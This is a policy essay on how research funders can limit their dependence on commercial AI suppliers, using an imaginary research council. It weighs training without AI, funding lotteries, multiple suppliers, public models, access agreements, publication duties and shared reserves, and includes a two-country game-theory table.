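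One way to prevent the loss of research skills is to train beginners without AI. Heidari and Mohseni propose keeping AI out of a beginner's skill-building work until senior colleagues judge the beginner competent, rather than for a fixed time. The ban shouldn't cover AI tutors that explain a method, since the European Commission's *Friend or foe?* (2026) reports that students learn more when they use AI to build on their own understanding.

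This remedy would reduce the council's research output only slightly. If its 33 new researchers each worked six months without AI, and AI would have doubled their output, the council would lose about eight researcher-years of AI-assisted work, less than one percent of what its 1,000 researchers produce in a year.

Competition makes this difficult, because a student who learns slowly has fewer papers to show an employer. Heidari and Mohseni therefore propose that universities test skills directly, with oral defences and live analyses, and reward supervisors for what their former students achieve independently. Experienced staff may need practice as well. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because it feared constant use of autopilots was weakening their skills.

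### Money for questions the system ranks low

A funder can set aside part of its money for proposals that its AI system would reject. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery since 2013 to choose among unconventional proposals that meet its standard. If the imaginary council gave four of its 40 places to such a lottery, and those studies each had an 8 percent chance of success instead of 12 percent, it would expect to lose about one success every six years.

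The lottery won't add much variety if every applicant asks the same model for ideas. The council could ask applicants to write some proposals without AI, but it could check this only by watching them work.

Governments also have reasons to concentrate research resources in a few areas. The UK government's *AI for Science Strategy* (2025) focuses on five areas, including medical research and fusion energy. It sets up "missions" partly so that resources aren't "spread thinly across diffuse opportunities". This is sensible for a country that can't lead in everything, but researchers with questions outside the five areas will need another funder.

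### Other ways to get AI

To use several suppliers, the council has to do more than buy a second subscription. It has to keep its data in formats that both suppliers can read, secure the right to take its records away, and occasionally move a real project from one supplier to the other to check that it can switch. Two suppliers in the same country provide little protection against that country's government, as the June 2026 cut-off showed.

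Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that the council has downloaded, but its maker still chose what to train it for. Voters or scientists would oversee a publicly governed model and could ask for better coverage of neglected diseases, though a government could also shut it down. A model that is both open-weight and publicly governed would be safest.

Futurium's *Regulatory Clarity as an Enterprise Foundation* mentions one family of public models, Luciole. A French consortium has released its three models since February 2026 with money from Bpifrance, the state investment bank, but they are far smaller than frontier models. CFG proposes a much larger project that could train frontier models, a "CERN for AI" that several governments would run together, named after the European physics laboratory. CFG expects the largest training runs to cost more than $1 billion each by 2027. The UN panel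 also thinks developing AI may now take coalitions that pool money, data, computers and people.

A public computer is a more modest goal, and Britain has made more progress on it. It is spending £1 billion to expand public AI computing. Some projects can apply to use about 80 percent of the capacity of its AI supercomputers for two weeks. That is 1.4 million processor-hours, or more than 4,000 processors running day and night. During an interruption, the same machines could run open-weight models for hospitals and universities, though the strategy doesn't include a plan for this.

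A guaranteed-access agreement would require the supplier to give long notice before withdrawing a model. It could also place a copy of the model with a trusted third party, who would release it if the service stopped. Some software buyers already have this arrangement for source code, in case the maker goes bankrupt. The British strategy promises only to "explore access-models" for AI science tools. *Artificial Intelligence* (Vallance, 2026), a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, lists developing access models among the steps that will support researchers.

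A contract with a company can't stop a government from intervening. In March 2021 Italy blocked the export of 250,000 doses of AstraZeneca's covid vaccine that Australia had ordered. An agreement between governments might be stronger, but a government that expects to need an exception in a crisis will probably insist on one. It may also refuse to let a copy of a frontier model leave the country.

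### A duty to publish

A law could keep knowledge from accumulating with a few owners of AI systems by requiring them to publish the systems' discoveries after a fixed delay, perhaps two years. The requirement should also cover failures, and an independent panel could allow longer secrecy for dangerous results.

Clinical trials show how hard it is to enforce a duty to publish. A 2007 American law requires the sponsors of many trials to post their results, normally within a year of completion. In 2020 Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre found that sponsors had met the deadline for only 41 percent of more than 4,200 trials. The researchers could count the missing results because sponsors have to register a trial near its start. An AI company can test a thousand ideas on its own computers without telling anyone. A publication duty would therefore need a register of large research projects,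 and companies would object, with some justification, that the register revealed their plans to rivals.

Britain is trying a voluntary approach to collecting data that scientists rarely publish, such as negative results. Its strategy promises three to five pilot schemes and discussions with companies about access to their data.

### What current policies leave out

The British strategy is the most substantial of the recent policies that bear on these remedies. It has 15 actions and up to £137 million in funding. Over five years, it aims to start training at least 1,000 doctoral researchers who can combine AI with another science. They could learn to judge bought research well. But no action requires a public body to keep a reserve or prove that it can judge what it buys. The strategy treats falling behind in AI as the main danger and gives much less attention to depending on it.

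The fourth edition of the European Commission's non-binding guidelines on AI in research, from October 2026, names concentrated ownership of AI tools as a risk to European research and holds researchers and their institutions accountable for their use of AI. It now covers AI agents and gives more detailed advice on using AI to evaluate funding proposals, according to the Commission's announcement, *ERA Living Guidelines on the responsible use of Generative AI in research* (2026). The May edition also advised research organisations to run AI tools that they govern themselves, where possible and necessary, mainly to protect confidential data. Those tools could also help if a supplier withdrew.

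The Aspen Institute's *Building the Future of Science* (October 2026), an American policy playbook, addresses dependence more directly. The 47 people who took part in its discussions and reviews considered how public institutions could secure lasting access to computers and expertise, and how to use AI without weakening the human abilities that future discoveries depend on. Neither its recommendations nor the UN panel's report has legal force, and the UN report describes the evidence but leaves policy choices to governments. The panel warns that countries relying on foreign models may gain access to AI while losing practical control over its standards and safeguards.

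### Why good rules may not be adopted

A minister who pays for a reserve has to find the money this year, but the benefit may come under another government or never. If no interruption happens, the reserve will look like a waste. Slow planning is another obstacle. According to a meeting report published by NSERC, Canada's funding agency for science and engineering, much everyday research work is becoming "rentable by the hour", while universities and funders plan in cycles of several years. The council can buy an AI scientist in an afternoon, though a rule on how to use it might take five years.

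Even far-sighted governments might not act, because part of the benefit goes to other countries. The council's $15 million reserve saved an average of $20 million a year when a three-year interruption had a 5 percent chance of starting each year. If the chance is 2.5 percent, the average saving falls to $10 million, which is less than the reserve costs.

Suppose that two countries each have such a council. Each reserve is also worth $10 million a year to the other country, because its staff publish the supplier's errors and can help during an interruption. The table shows how much each country gains or loses, in millions of dollars a year, compared with what it would have if neither had a reserve.

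| | Country B keeps its reserve | Country B drops its reserve |
|---|---|---|
| **Country A keeps its reserve** | A +5, B +5 | A −5, B +10 |
| **Country A drops its reserve** | A +10, B −5 | A 0, B 0 |

If B keeps its reserve, A gets 10 by dropping its own and 5 by keeping it. If B drops its reserve, A gets 0 by dropping its own and loses 5 by keeping it. A therefore does better without a reserve whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both drop their reserves and get 0, though each would get 5 if both kept theirs.

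This happens whenever a reserve costs more than it is worth to its owner but less than it is worth to both countries together. The table also assumes that each country decides once, cares only about its own gains and can't make a binding promise. Several changes would alter the result:

- **The reserve pays for itself.** Above a 3.75 percent annual chance of interruption, each country gains by keeping a reserve whatever the other does. The same is true at 2.5 percent if the team's everyday work of judging research is worth more than $5 million a year.
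- **The other country gains little.** If each reserve is worth less than $5 million to the other country, both are better off with no reserves.
- **The choice repeats.** Suppose each country keeps its reserve only as long as the other does. Dropping it brings 10 once and then nothing, while keeping it brings 5 every year. Both will keep their reserves if they value next year's money at least half as much as this year's.
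- **A treaty sets a penalty.** Any fine above $5 million a year makes keeping the reserve the better choice.

Oil importers have dealt with a similar problem. Since the 1970s, members of the International Energy Agency have agreed to hold emergency stocks, now equal to at least 90 days of net imports, partly because one country's stocks help to steady the price for everyone. Most comply, but Australia fell below the requirement in 2012 and stayed there for years without a penalty. Research capacity is also harder to measure than oil, so a country could easily keep a research reserve that existed only on paper.

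### How to measure capacity

Counting researchers or publications would not reveal that a reserve of independent researchers exists only on paper, because 1,000 people who only operate the supplier's system can look very productive. The British government plans a national survey that should show how widely scientists use AI in different fields and at different career stages, but a survey of use can't show what they could do without AI.

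Performance tests would be more informative. An outside examiner could plant faults in 40 studies and count how many the council's staff found without the supplier's help. The yearly drill would show how quickly they could restart a project. Heidari and Mohseni suggest also measuring the gap between the results a field has confirmed and those it understands. They would let each field decide how large a gap to accept.

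If the staff find 30 of the 40 planted faults, their score is 75 percent, but with so few faults their true ability could easily be 65 or 85 percent. A drop to 26 the next year might be bad luck. The council would need several years of results, or many more faults, to be confident that its staff were losing skill. It would also have to vary the faults so that staff didn't just learn to pass the test.

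### Who should pay

In the two-country example, the council's reserve is worth $10 million to its own country and costs $15 million. The council's government could reasonably pay the first $10 million, and a fund that both countries contribute to could pay the other $5 million. Alternatively, a levy on bought research could pay for the reserve. If the council spends $150 million a year with its supplier, a 10 percent levy would cover the full cost, and its revenue would grow as the council delegated more.

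The supplier could be made to pay directly, since it profits from the council's dependence. But it would probably raise its prices to recover the money, and a team it funded might hesitate to criticise its results. Drug companies have paid fees toward the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their products since 1992. The fees have made reviews faster, but critics worry that the agency has grown too close to the industry.

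A poor country can't keep 100 researchers in reserve for every field. Ten countries could share one team for $1.5 million each, but they would have to agree in advance whose outbreak the team would investigate first. The UN panel mentions the Secretary-General's proposed Global Fund on AI, which might help pay for such teams if it covered salaries as well as computers.

### Whether the rules protect patients or researchers

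Patients have good reason to be suspicious of these rules, because researchers would write many of them and the rules would keep researchers in work. Heidari and Mohseni would still let doctors use unexplained treatments that work, but they admit that money their rules direct to explaining such results can't go to finding new ones.

Suppose the council saves one life for every $50,000 it spends on AI research. Spending $15 million a year on the reserve instead would mean saving 300 fewer lives a year. Suppose also that the reserve would preserve two years of research in a three-year interruption, and that each year of research saves 4,000 lives. If the annual chance of such an interruption is 5 percent, the reserve saves an average of 400 lives a year and is worth having. If the chance is 2.5 percent, the average is only 200. At that chance, if the reserve did nothing else, the objection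 would be right and the council should close it. If it also saved 200 lives a year in the other country, it would be worth keeping for the two countries together, but the council would save an average of 100 fewer of its own patients a year than it would without the reserve.

A rule is easier to defend if it protects an ability instead of a number of jobs. If 60 scientists did as well as 100 in the yearly drill, the council should keep 60 and spend the difference on treatments. Patients should have a say in the size of the reserve, since they bear the risk either way.

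By this standard, some of Heidari and Mohseni's defaults look too strict. One would reserve criticism of published papers for humans, to preserve people's ability to judge one another's work. But if an AI system noticed that a published dose was dangerously high, the council should want it to warn people immediately, and the council's pharmacologists could check the calculation afterwards.
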